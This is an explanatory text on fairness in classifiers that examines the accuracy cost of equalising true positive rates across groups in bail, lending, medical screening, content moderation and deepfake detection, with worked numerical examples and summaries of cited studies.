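To raise B's TPR, the operator needs 15 more real cases and can find them only among people at risk 0.4. The operator must flag 37.5 of these people on average, 22.5 of whom are non-cases. To lower A's TPR, the operator stops flagging 20 people at risk 0.9, which avoids two false alarms but misses 18 real cases.

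Raising B's TPR adds the fewest errors here. It adds 7.5 errors for a TPR increase of 0.15, so $\lambda$ is 50, and the formulas give thresholds of 0.63 for A and 0.40 for B. B's threshold equals the risk of the people whom the operator flags at random. A's threshold rises, but nobody in A has a risk between 0.50 and 0.63, so no decision in A changes. In most real populations some people do fall in that range, and they would lose their flags, which is how levelling down usually happens.

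A developer can also allow a small gap between the groups' true positive rates. In this example, every 0.01 of permitted gap prevents half an error. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) gives the thresholds for any permitted gap and proposes estimating the best possible trade-off from soft labels, which are probabilities instead of yes or no. A developer could then see how much of a model's inaccuracy comes from the fairness requirement and how much from the model itself.

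### The cost in bail decisions

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the tradeoff using data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They assumed that the court detains 30% of defendants and wants to prevent as much violent crime as possible. With a single risk threshold, the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

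Equalising those last two rates, which are FPRs, would increase violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%. About 14% of the detained defendants would be people the single threshold would have released. Demographic parity would increase violent crime by 9%. "Violent crime" here means an arrest for a violent crime within two years, so these estimates depend on how evenly the police make arrests.

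The paper's theorem is also about equal FPRs rather than equal TPRs, but relabelling turns one into the other. If the court flags people for release instead of detention, the positive cases are people who would not commit a violent crime. Detaining one of them is then a false negative, so equal FPRs under the original labels are equal TPRs under the new ones. The 7% estimate therefore applies to equal opportunity for release.

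Corbett-Davies and colleagues also point out that the conflict can arise between groups with equal base rates, as in the previous section's example with TPRs of 0.90 and 0.60.

### The cost in lending

Hardt and colleagues measured the cost in profit, using 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk credit scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The positive cases were people who didn't default. The groups were Asian, Black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic people.

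Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for prime-rate loans, which corresponds to a non-default rate of 82%. Hardt and colleagues therefore assumed that a lender breaks even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting. By the formula above, a loan to a defaulter then costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing someone who would have paid. They calculated the most profitable thresholds under five policies:

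| Policy | What is the same for every group | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Risk at the threshold | 100% |
| Race-blind | Score at the threshold | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | TPR | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | TPR and FPR | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Share of people who qualify | 69.8% |

The maximum-profit and race-blind policies differed because the same score corresponded to somewhat different default rates in different groups. Using one score threshold for everyone cost the lender almost nothing. Under both policies, Black people who wouldn't default had a much harder time qualifying than other non-defaulters, while under demographic parity they had an easier time. The equal opportunity thresholds lay between those of demographic parity and the other two policies. Equal opportunity cost the lender 7.2% of the maximum profit, compared with 30.2% for demographic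 parity.

Equalized odds cost almost three times as much as equal opportunity. The scores predicted default best for white people, and equalized odds doesn't let a lender benefit from that extra accuracy. The lender then lends more cautiously, so non-defaulters in every group find it slightly harder to get a loan than under equal opportunity.

These percentages apply to a lender that breaks even at 82% and would change with the cost of a default. Defaulting on any account is also much more common than defaulting on a particular new loan, which happened about 2% of the time at the same score. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader definition of default because it makes the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds easier to see. Profit also doesn't include what a loan is worth to the borrower.

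### Better scores

A perfect predictor satisfies equal opportunity at no cost, and Hardt and colleagues expect the cost to shrink as predictions improve. That is true in the long run, but an improvement for one group can temporarily increase it. Suppose a new feature separates B's members more clearly, while A's risks stay at 0.9 and 0.3:

| Risks in B | TPR in A and B, single threshold | Errors, single threshold | Fewest errors with equal TPRs |
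|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.75 and 0.60 | 120 | 127.5 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.75 and 0.90 | 60 | 73.3 |

In the second row, the better score removes the TPR gap, so requiring equality adds no errors. In the third row, the score has improved further, but A now has the lower TPR, and requiring equality adds 13.3 errors, more than in the first row. The way to equalize the TPRs with the fewest added errors is to lower B's TPR to 0.75. Even so, the detector with equal TPRs in the third row makes far fewer errors than the unconstrained detector in the first, so improving the score reduces errors more than any change the operator can make to the thresholds.

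### Biased training data

The losses discussed so far are in true accuracy, but a developer sees only accuracy on labelled data. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that when the data are biased against one group, requiring equal opportunity during training can recover the classifier with the highest true accuracy.

In their model, the best possible rule flags the same share of both groups and is wrong equally often in both, so the base rates are equal. The training data are accurate for the advantaged group, but some real cases in the disadvantaged group are missing or labeled as non-cases.

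For example, suppose the disadvantaged group has 180 people and two thirds of its real cases never reach the training data:

| Disadvantaged group | Real cases, population | Non-cases, population | Real cases, training data | Non-cases, training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule flags | 60 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Best rule doesn't flag | 30 | 60 | 10 | 60 |

The rule that is best in the population makes 40 errors in this group on the training data, while flagging nobody makes only 30. Ordinary training therefore produces a rule that flags nobody. In the population, that rule makes 90 errors instead of 60.

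Equal opportunity prevents this. A rule that flags nobody in the disadvantaged group has a TPR of zero there, so it has to flag nobody in the advantaged group either. If the advantaged group has 540 people and otherwise looks the same, its errors would rise from 180 to 270. Across both groups, flagging nobody makes 300 errors on the training data and the best rule makes 220, so training picks the best rule. The best rule also satisfies the constraint, because real cases went missing at the same rate everywhere. Its TPR in the disadvantaged group is two thirds both on the training data (20/30) and in the population (60/90).

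For missing real cases, the method works if

$$(1-s)(1-2\eta) + s\left((1-\eta)\beta - \eta\right) > 0,$$

where $s$ is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, $\eta$ is the best rule's error rate and $\beta$ is the share of the group's real cases that remain in the data. The left side is 0.22 in the example. If the disadvantaged group makes up at most a quarter of the population and $\eta$ is below a third, the method works however strong the bias is, even when some labels are also wrong.

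Equalized odds works in fewer situations than equal opportunity. When real cases are labeled as non-cases, a detector that correctly flags them appears to raise false alarms, so the best rule seems to have unequal false positive rates. Another remedy is to give the affected group's remaining real cases more weight until the base rates match. This works when there are only missing cases or only wrong labels, but can fail when the data has both.

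In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2024) prove that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in the original model. They also extend the result to populations where some people are harder to classify than others, and to classifiers that may decline to judge uncertain cases. For more general data, they require that the best classifier already satisfies equal opportunity and remains the best when the data change slightly. They also show that recovery can fail if the same bias affects the data repeatedly, such as at several stages of a data pipeline.

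All these proofs assume unlimited data and a bias that doesn't depend on a person's other features. The second assumption would fail for the undiagnosed patients in the previous section, whose illnesses looked less typical than those of diagnosed patients. The TPR measured on diagnosed patients was therefore too high, and matching it across groups wouldn't have helped training find the best rule.

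### Rare cases

When real cases are rare, even true accuracy is a poor measure of what is lost by equalizing true positive rates. Suppose two groups have 10,000 people each and a base rate of 1%, and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold that minimizes the expected harm from errors is a risk of 1/21, or about 0.048. In the first group, 1,000 people have a risk of 0.08 and the rest are well below the threshold. In the second group, 1,000 people have a risk of 0.06, 750 have a risk of 0.04 and the rest have lower risks.

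| | TPRs | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy | Cost in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 and 0 | 0 | 200 | 0.990 | 4,000 |
| Single threshold | 0.80 and 0.60 | 1,860 | 60 | 0.904 | 3,060 |
| Equal TPRs | 0.80 and 0.80 | 2,340 | 40 | 0.881 | 3,140 |

Flagging nobody is the most accurate option and satisfies equal opportunity, but it has the highest weighted error when each miss counts as 20 false alarms. Requiring equal TPRs at 0.80 lowers accuracy by 2.3 percentage points because it adds 480 false alarms while catching 20 more real cases. This raises the weighted error by less than 3%. If the operator counted each miss as 24 false alarms instead, the requirement would leave the weighted error unchanged.

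### A fixed number of places

Requiring equal true positive rates can reduce accuracy far more when the operator can flag only a fixed number of people. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, study decisions such as who gets a specialist appointment or a place in a programme for gifted children. They define the price of fairness as the number of real cases found without a fairness requirement divided by the number found with it, and prove that this ratio has no upper limit under equal opportunity.

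A hypothetical hospital can scan 100 people from two groups of 1,000, each with 100 real cases. Its detector identifies every real case in the first group but can't tell who is a case in the second, so it assigns everyone there a risk of 0.1.

| Rule | Scans for each group | Real cases found | TPRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most cases | 100 and 0 | 100 | 1.0 and 0 |
| Equal opportunity | 9 and 91 | 18 | 0.09 and 0.09 |
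| Achievable equal opportunity | 50 and 50 | 55 | 0.50 and 0.05 |

Equal opportunity gives nine in ten scans to the group where scans are least useful, and the hospital would find about 5.5 times as many cases without it. If each group had 10,000 people and still only 100 real cases, the hospital would find about two cases instead of 100, a factor of about 50. Maximising worst-case TPR gives the same result here, because the two TPRs are equal and moving a scan from either group to the other would lower the minimum. Equal opportunity was a milder requirement than demographic parity in the lending study, but it is stricter here because demographic parity would split the scans evenly.

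Bachmat and Livni Navon propose an alternative called achievable equal opportunity, which compares the real cases found in each group with the number the hospital could have found by giving that group every scan. That number is 100 in the first group and 10 in the second. With $m$ groups, a hospital using this measure always finds at least $1/m$ of the cases it could find without a fairness requirement. They prove a similar guarantee for proportional fairness, which maximises the product of the groups' true positive counts when the groups are the same size. Both measures split the scans evenly in this example.

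Achievable equal opportunity bounds the loss of accuracy by giving up equal TPRs. The second group's TPR is a tenth of the first's, and the hospital has little reason to learn more about the second group, because having poor information about it lowers the target TPR as well as the actual one. The example is extreme, though. A hospital that could identify nobody at risk in one group would do better to spend money on examinations for that group than to scan people in it at random.

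### A cap on false alarms

The approach named after the statisticians Neyman and Pearson limits the rate of one error and minimizes the other. It suits some decision makers because they find it easier to name the highest rate of one error they can accept than to say how much worse that error is than the other. *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2023) combines this approach with equal opportunity. A bank might limit the share of defaulters who get loans to 10% and the TPR gap to 0.10, then refuse as few good borrowers as possible. The best rule again has one threshold per group.

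In their example, two equally large groups have scores that follow normal distributions. Non-cases average 0 and real cases average 4 in both groups, but the standard deviation is 1 in the first group and 3 in the second, so the score is much less informative there:

| Thresholds | Overall FPR | TPR, first group | TPR, second group | Overall FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 and 2.58 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.198 |
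| 3.20 and 2.53 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.262 |

Almost all of the improvement in the gap comes from the first group's loss. Raising its threshold frees very few false alarms, because it had hardly any, so the second group gains less than one percentage point. (Fan and colleagues describe the shared threshold as the best rule without a limit on the gap. But thresholds of about 2.08 and 2.73 also meet the cap and lower the overall FNR to 0.182, so the true cost of the limit is somewhat higher than the table suggests.)

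They also provide an algorithm for finite samples. A threshold that barely meets the cap on test data will exceed it in the wider population about half the time, so the algorithm sets stricter thresholds to keep the chance of exceeding the cap below a level the user chooses. With a cap of 10% and a 10% chance of exceeding it, the algorithm needs at least 29 held-out non-cases in each group. It controls the TPR gap in a similar way, but that guarantee becomes exact only as the sample grows.

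### Equalities that exclude each other

If groups have different base rates, some combinations of equal measures are impossible whatever they cost. For a group with base rate $p$ and precision $v$, the definitions of the rates imply

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times \text{TPR}.$$

If two groups have base rates of 0.40 and 0.20, and a detector has a precision of 0.80 and a TPR of 0.60 in both, its FPRs must be 0.10 and 0.0375. Equal opportunity is therefore compatible with equal precision, but equalized odds, which also requires equal FPRs, is not, unless the detector raises no false alarms or finds no real cases. Camp credits this incompatibility to Chouldechova and to Kleinberg and colleagues, who published it in 2017, after the developer of COMPAS had responded to ProPublica's criticism by pointing to the tool's equal precision.

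Kleinberg and colleagues also proved a version for scores. When base rates differ between groups and predictions are imperfect, a calibrated score can't have both the same average for real cases in every group and the same average for non-cases in every group. Pleiss and colleagues showed that a calibrated score can satisfy one such requirement, but essentially only by randomising some predictions.

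An operator can still use calibrated scores and equalise TPRs with separate thresholds, because the thresholds change the decisions but not the scores. With a single threshold, however, Camp proves that under the conditions described in the previous section, the group with the higher base rate has a higher TPR, a higher FPR, a larger share of people flagged and, almost always, a higher precision. Not even one of the first three measures can therefore be equal across groups.

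Equal accuracy conflicts with equalized odds as well. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, study detectors that identify which groups a post is about. In their example, 100 of 200 posts are about one group and 20 of 200 are about another. With a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.30 for both, accuracy is 0.75 for the first group and 0.71 for the second. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, their accuracies differ by

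$$(p_1 - p_2) \times (\text{TPR} + \text{FPR} - 1).$$

Gupta and colleagues conclude that equalized odds and equal accuracy can coexist only if the base rates are equal or the detector guesses at random. But under the accuracy formula, they can also coexist if the detector's TPR equals one minus its FPR. For example, a TPR of 0.77 and an FPR of 0.23 give an accuracy of 0.77 at any base rate.

### What the other two measures cost

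Worst-case TPR and the standard deviation also trade against accuracy, but they move different thresholds. For Detector 1, with group TPRs of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.60, a small penalty on the TPR gap raises the threshold for group 1 and lowers it for group 4. A reward for worst-case TPR only lowers the threshold for group 4. A penalty of strength $\mu$ on the variance affects every group whose TPR differs from the mean:

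$$r > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN} - \dfrac{2\mu}{K P_g}\left(\text{TPR}_g - \overline{\text{TPR}}\right)}.$$

Groups 1, 2 and 3 all have TPRs above the mean of 0.7875, so the developer raises their thresholds to reduce the standard deviation. The classifier then misses more real cases in all three groups, compared with one group when the developer reduces the gap and none when the developer raises worst-case TPR.

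With only two groups, the standard deviation is half the gap, so reducing it to zero in the example with groups A and B costs the same 7.5 errors. Worst-case TPR has no such natural stopping point:

| Lowest TPR required | Fewest errors |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 120 |
| 0.70 | 125 |
| 0.75 | 127.5 |
| 0.80 | 138 |
| 1.0 | 180 |

Each 0.01 increase in the TPR floor adds half an error up to 0.75, because only B's TPR has to rise. Above 0.75, A's TPR has to rise too, and the operator can find A's remaining real cases only among people at risk 0.3. Each 0.01 increase then adds 2.1 errors. A developer choosing a floor could reasonably look for a point like this, where each additional real case found starts to add many more errors.

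The drops in accuracy described above all rest on the assumption that the developer knows everyone's risk. A trained model may still be able to improve for every group, in which case a fairness penalty doesn't always lower accuracy. Gupta and colleagues trained a detector on about 36,000 social media posts with labels for seven racial and ethnic groups, using a penalty on differences between the groups' losses. The lowest balanced accuracy of any group rose from 65.0% to 78.3%, and the average rose from 77.3% to 82.0%. The Black group, which had the most posts, fell from 86.9% to 83.9%. On a second dataset, the lowest group's balanced accuracy rose by only 1.5 points and the average stayed at 74.7%.

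They also tested the kind of loss-difference penalty that Shen and colleagues used for equal opportunity. On the first dataset, it raised average recall (TPR) from 0.58 to 0.71 but reduced average precision from 0.71 to 0.54. Their own penalty reached a recall of 0.68 with a precision of 0.79.

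## Whether to judge detectors by their true positives

Equal opportunity, worst-case TPR and the standard deviation of TPR all leave out false alarms. That makes sense when finding real cases matters far more than avoiding false alarms, as it often does in screening for a dangerous disease, but much less sense when a flag leads to punishment, because the detector's mistakes then do the most harm to the people it wrongly flags.

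### Arguments for the TPR

One reason to focus on the TPR is that a miss often does more harm than a false alarm. A missed tumour can kill, while a false alarm may only mean another scan. This is a reason to set a low threshold, which raises the TPR in every group, but not a reason to make the TPRs equal.

A better argument for equality is that people with the same need have the same claim to detection. Two people with the same disease should have the same chance of a diagnosis, whichever group they belong to. Grazioso and colleagues point out that comparing TPRs reflects the viewpoint of the people being assessed, whereas comparing precision reflects that of the decision maker, who wants to know how far to trust a flag.

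Another argument for judging detectors by their true positives is statistical. When real cases are rare, a detector that never flags anything can still be highly accurate. Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, gave this warning to 24 machine learning practitioners before asking them to choose between three detectors of toxic comments. But such a detector has a balanced accuracy of only 50%, and balanced accuracy also counts false alarms. The rarity of real cases is therefore a good reason to distrust accuracy, but not to ignore false alarms.

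### Disease detection

Grazioso and colleagues give the example of a detector for a severe disease that has a TPR of 90% in one group and 60% in another. Sick people in the second group are four times as likely to go undiagnosed. Suppose each group has 10,000 members, 100 of them sick, and the FPR is 0.10 in both. Accuracy is then 0.900 in the first group and 0.897 in the second, so the difference in TPR is almost invisible in the accuracy figures.

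All the arguments for the TPR apply here. A miss may be fatal, the sick people in both groups need the same treatment, and the disease is rare. But the detector also raises 990 false alarms in each group. These may be acceptable for the sake of finding 60 or 90 sick people if a flag leads to a second scan, but they would not be if it led straight to chemotherapy.

*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Facebook, uses an imaginary chemotherapy example to argue that equal TPRs can be the wrong aim even in medicine. In the example, missing a cancer is four times as bad as treating someone without cancer, so a doctor should treat everyone whose risk is above 20%. The women and men have different risks, and this rule misses 22% of the women's cancers and 43% of the men's.

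To find more of the men's cancers, the doctor would have to treat twelve more men, whose risk is about 16%. Two of them have cancer, and the other ten would have chemotherapy they didn't need. Under the assumed harms, treating all twelve would cause 10 units of harm and prevent 8. Men as a group would be slightly worse off, although their TPR would rise from 57% to 86%.

This is the problem of infra-marginality again, but here equalizing TPRs would harm the group it is meant to help. Bakalar and colleagues add that the best treatment can widen a TPR gap. If the cancer were more aggressive in women, the doctor should use a lower risk threshold for treating women than for treating men, which could raise the women's TPR further above the men's.

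Their argument is convincing if the doctor can't estimate the men's risks any better. But a hospital that found it was missing 43% of men's cancers should first check whether a better test could separate the two men with cancer from the other ten.

### Detecting people near cars

The case for the TPR is stronger in person detection. A miss can kill a pedestrian. A false alarm may make a car brake for a shadow, which can endanger people in that car or the one behind, but the shadow has no demographic group. An auditor can therefore compare TPRs, but not FPRs, between groups of pedestrians.

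Wasif and colleagues tested their training method, RESFL, on FACET, a set of 32,000 photographs showing more than 50,000 people, whom they divided into ten groups by skin tone. RESFL is a form of federated learning that gives more weight to updates from participants whose models are similarly certain about every group. Compared with ordinary federated training, it reduced the TPR gap from 0.236 to 0.196 and raised mean average precision, which reflects missed people, false detections and badly placed boxes, from 0.638 to 0.665.

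The better overall score makes it less likely that the gap shrank only through levelling down. But the gap doesn't show how many pedestrians the detector misses, so a safety regulator should also ask for the lowest TPR across groups.

A detector's measured fairness also depends on the test conditions. Wasif and colleagues also ran RESFL in a driving simulator, where they scored unfairness by averaging the TPR gap with a measure of how unequally the groups received favourable outcomes. Mean average precision fell from 0.46 in clear weather to 0.17 in the densest fog, while the unfairness score rose from 0.24 to 0.50, partly because small or dark objects disappeared from view first. If a manufacturer equalised TPRs only in clear weather, its detector could still have a large gap in fog, when it misses the most people.

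### When a flag is a penalty

In criminal justice, a flag can lead to detention. Grazioso and colleagues describe a risk assessment with an FPR of 10% in one group and 30% in another. A person in the second group who wouldn't reoffend is three times as likely to be rated "high risk" as such a person in the first. If the TPR were 80% in both groups, the assessment would still satisfy equal opportunity.

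Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, found a similar problem in a Google product. Their classifier predicted whether items broke the product's rules, and the company acted against flagged items. For two groups of users, the FPR was 5.3 and 2.18 times as high as for users outside the group. The limited data on misses suggested that the FNR was generally lower for these groups. Judged by its TPR, the classifier would therefore probably have appeared to work better for them.

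Some of the difference may have come from the items rather than the classifier. In a sample scored by human raters, more of the harmless items from these groups were close to breaking the rules. As with differing risk, this would raise the groups' FPRs even if the classifier treated similar items alike.

Beutel and colleagues therefore compared items with the same average human rating, an approach they call conditional equality. This explained only part of the gap in FPR. Also, if the raters tend to see harmless items from one group as borderline, conditioning on their ratings hides the bias.

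*Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024) reports tests in which PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, judged whether public comments mentioning different identities were toxic. The false positive rate (FPR) was 1.89 times as high for the Muslim group as for the Christian group, and 1.48 times as high for the Jewish group. For a classifier trained on the model's internal representations, the ratios were 2.24 and 1.71. When the researchers asked the model to be as fair as possible, the FPRs for the Muslim and Jewish groups were still about 40% higher than for the Christian group.

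Both papers call equal FPRs "equality of opportunity" or "equal opportunity", the name that Hardt and colleagues gave to equal TPRs. As in the bail example, swapping the positive and negative classes turns equal FPRs into equal TPRs. If "harmless" is the positive class, the share of harmless posts that stay up is a TPR. But anyone who compares "equal opportunity gaps" from different papers needs to check whether they concern misses or false alarms.

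### Objections from bullying removal

Bakalar and colleagues also explain why they chose not to equalise error rates in an example about removing posts that break a platform's rules on bullying. They group posts by author and suppose that group A posts more bullying than group B. A shared threshold would normally give A the higher TPR and FPR, so the platform would have to be more lenient with A than with B to equalise either rate. They argue that this makes sense only if bullying does less harm when it comes from A.

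A method they use to study human reviewers shows how large the difference in standards can be. Signal detection theory, which comes from psychology, treats a reviewer's impression of a post as a number. For harmless posts, the numbers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For bullying posts, the mean is $d$ and the standard deviation is the same. The reviewer removes any post whose number exceeds a threshold $t$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the reviewer's error rates give

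$$t = \Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FPR}), \qquad d = t - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FNR}),$$

and the chance that a post exactly at the threshold is bullying is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-p}{p}\, e^{-td + d^2/2}},$$

where $p$ is the group's base rate. Suppose reviewers have an FPR of 0.05 and an FNR of 0.20 for both groups, so that $t$ is 1.64 and $d$ is 2.49. If 10% of A's posts and 2% of B's are bullying, a post at the threshold has a 23% chance of being bullying if it comes from A and a 5% chance if it comes from B. The reviewers satisfy equalized odds, but they remove B's posts on much weaker evidence.

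Bakalar and colleagues also object that error rates depend on how many easy decisions there are, as in the earlier example of minor drug crimes. If a group's members post more birthday greetings, the group's FPR falls, even though the platform treats the difficult posts the same as before.

Bad actors could exploit this. Suppose a group writes 100 bullying posts, of which the platform finds 60, and other groups also have a TPR of 0.60. Some members then add 100 crude insults that any detector would catch. The group's TPR rises to 160/200 = 0.80. To bring it back to 0.60, the platform has to find only 120 of the 200 posts. If it still catches all the crude insults, it will find only 20 of the original 100 posts instead of 60.

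This objection matters less in medicine, because patients can't create large numbers of easily detected tumours. It is more serious online, including when the groups are the people under attack. Outsiders could raise a group's TPR by posting crude abuse about it. A platform that requires equal TPRs would then have a reason to let subtler abuse of that group through.

Bakalar and colleagues compare the share of posts with scores near the threshold that really are bullying, rather than error rates. If each type of error is as harmful in one group as in the other, this share should be the same in both. Birthday greetings and crude insults have almost no effect on it because their scores are nowhere near the threshold. But like adjusted TPR, the comparison can't reveal that the scores are uninformative for one group, so a platform that finds most bullying by A and almost none by B could still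 pass.

### Authors and targets

Grouping hateful posts by author instead of by target can reverse which group has the lower TPR. Suppose members of group X write 100 hateful posts about group Y, and members of Y write 100 about X. The detector finds 60 of the posts by X and 90 of those by Y:

| Posts grouped by | TPR for X | TPR for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Author | 0.60 | 0.90 |

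The detector protects Y's members poorly, missing 40% of the attacks on them. It also removes a larger share of the hateful posts they write than of those X's members write. An auditor who groups the posts by author and looks for the lowest TPR would pick out X, the group that the platform treats more leniently.

For people who write posts, false alarms are usually the greater concern. Someone whose harmless post is removed has a stronger complaint than someone whose hate speech is removed while other people's stays up. False alarms can also harm the groups that hate speech targets, because their members often write about themselves. They may describe their lives, quote an insult to condemn it, or use a reclaimed slur among friends. A detector that appears to protect gay people can silence them if it treats the word "gay" as a sign of hate.

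### An audit of five moderation services

Hartmann and colleagues tested commercial services from Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Jigsaw in 2024. Besides ToxiGen, they used Civil Comments, which contains longer comments written by people, HateXplain, which contains short posts, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which focuses on stereotypes and implied insults. The table gives each service's TPR followed by its FPR, in per cent:

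| Service | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 48 / 7 | 92 / 8 | 80 / 44 | 75 / 13 |
| Google | 65 / 39 | 98 / 58 | 96 / 77 | 78 / 50 |
| OpenAI | 46 / 6 | 74 / 17 | 91 / 41 | 47 / 9 |
| Microsoft | 36 / 16 | 72 / 20 | 90 / 61 | 58 / 32 |
| Perspective | 25 / 1 | 79 / 3 | 79 / 42 | 45 / 22 |

(For OpenAI on ToxiGen, Hartmann and colleagues print an FNR of 33.2%, which doesn't fit their accuracy of 70.3% on balanced data. The table uses the FNR of about 54% that does fit.)

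On all four datasets, Google's service has the highest TPR but also the highest FPR and the lowest AUC, so its high TPRs come from flagging more items, not from better scores.

The results for individual groups show this more clearly. ToxiGen has 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them hateful, and Google's service flagged 385. It therefore missed at most 15 of the 200 hateful texts, so its TPR was at least 92.5%. The service protects Jewish people very well by this measure, but it also flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts. Hartmann and colleagues report FPRs of up to 99% for the service on texts about Jewish and disabled people.

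Hartmann and colleagues compared groups without choosing a threshold by calculating a "pinned" AUC for each one, using a sample in which half the texts were about the group and half came from the whole dataset. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. On ToxiGen, the pinned AUC of Google's service was 76% for women, 49% for Jewish people and 41% for disabled people, while OpenAI's ranged only from 82% for women to 93% for disabled people. Some groups are small (only 202 texts were about women, for example), so minor differences may be due to chance.

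Most services missed many hateful texts about disabled people. The services also often missed hateful texts about Asian and Latino people, especially Microsoft's. To look for the cause, Hartmann and colleagues changed only the group's name in a sentence, for example from "straight" to "gay", and compared the scores. Sentences about gay people scored 0.24 higher on average. Sentences about Latino people often scored lower than the same sentences about white people.

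If a detector raises or lowers its scores for all texts that name a group, the group's TPR and FPR rise or fall together at a fixed threshold. A high TPR can therefore result from bias against the group. It also doesn't guarantee that a detector catches subtler attacks, because the services often missed hateful texts that avoided the group's usual name or only implied an insult.

### Two ways to judge deepfake detectors

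Deepfake detectors try to tell fake pictures of faces from real ones, and researchers disagree about which errors to prioritize. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FairReL*, mainly compare false positive rates, because wrongly calling a real face fake can harm an innocent person. They found that an older detector, Xception, wrongly labeled Black women's faces as fake more than three times as often as white men's.

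A developer could shrink a gap in FPR by raising the threshold until the detector flags almost nothing. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it found 90% of the fakes in validation data from the collection it was trained on. This doesn't guarantee the same TPR for every group or on new data, so they also report the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap. On DFDC, a difficult collection of videos that the detectors hadn't seen in training, the larger gap was 30 points for their own method and 41 points for GenD, which had the best overall AUC.

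*Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues, 2026) uses the larger of the two gaps as its main measure. On 329,309 test images, with six groups defined by gender and skin tone, its method reduced this gap to 1.5 points, compared with 9.6 points for the next best detector. The papers use different data and thresholds, so their results don't show which method is better.

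As Detector 4 showed, using both gaps doesn't rule out a useless detector. In a smaller training run, Ezeakunne and colleagues added a penalty on differences in FPR without the main part of their method, and the detector learned to label every image as fake, which made both gaps zero. Their full method avoided this.

Both papers group images by the face shown, and the person shown can suffer from either error. A missed fake may humiliate them, and a false alarm may discredit a genuine photograph that they need as evidence. This is a good reason to compare both rates across groups, but papers should report the two gaps separately, because the larger gap alone doesn't show which error causes it. A court that uses a detector to challenge evidence should worry more about false alarms, while a service that searches for fake intimate pictures of its users should worry more about misses.

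### What "positive" means

Even in medicine, a detector can have a high TPR and still miss most of the sick people. With the "No Finding" label for chest X-rays, a missed disease counts as a false positive, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) measured underdiagnosis by the FPR.

The disease detector with TPRs of 90% and 60%, and an FPR of 0.10 in both groups, looks quite different when an auditor codes its results this way:

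| Positive means | Rate | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | TPR | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Disease | FPR | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| No Finding | TPR | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| No Finding | FPR | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

With "No Finding" as the positive class, all three measures depend only on how often the detector correctly labels healthy people. The detector satisfies equal opportunity, its worst-case TPR is 0.90 and the standard deviation of its TPRs is zero, but it still misses 40% of the sick people in the second group.

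Equalized odds doesn't have this problem, because swapping which class is coded as positive only exchanges the TPR gap and the FPR gap. The larger of the two gaps also stays the same. Anyone who reports only TPRs should state in plain words what the detector finds, for example "the share of patients with a collapsed lung whom the detector flags".

### Choosing which errors to compare

The choice depends mainly on who bears each error:

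| Detector | Who bears a miss | Who bears a false alarm | What to compare between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer screening | The patient | The patient, through further tests | TPR, with a limit on the FPR |
| Person detection for cars | The pedestrian | People in cars | TPR |
| Hate speech, grouped by target | The people attacked | Authors, often from the same group | TPR and FPR |
| Bullying, grouped by author | Other users | The author | FPR, or the evidence at the threshold |
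| Criminal risk | Possible victims | The defendant | FPR |
| Deepfakes, grouped by face | The person shown, and viewers | The person shown | TPR and FPR |

Whether to judge a detector by its true positives can depend on what happens to the posts it flags. The bullying system that Bakalar and colleagues describe uses scores both to send posts to human reviewers and to remove the most obvious cases automatically. At the review threshold, a false alarm mostly wastes a reviewer's time, while a bullying post that never reaches a reviewer may stay up, so the platform should compare TPRs there. The FPR matters more at the threshold for automatic removal, because a missed post can still go to a reviewer, but a harmless post may be removed without anyone looking at it.

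False alarms can still do harm when humans review the flags. Hartmann and colleagues warn that moderators may trust the software too much and simply confirm its flags. A platform can check for this by measuring the FPR of the final decisions. It can also reduce the harm from a false alarm by choosing a milder response than removal, such as adding a warning label or no longer recommending the post.

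Finally, the auditor has to decide how far to trust the labels. Two of Hartmann's team reread a sample of the services' apparent mistakes. They disagreed with the label or were unsure in 19% to 30% of the apparent misses and 11% to 24% of the apparent false alarms, depending on the service. So some of the measured errors were probably not errors.

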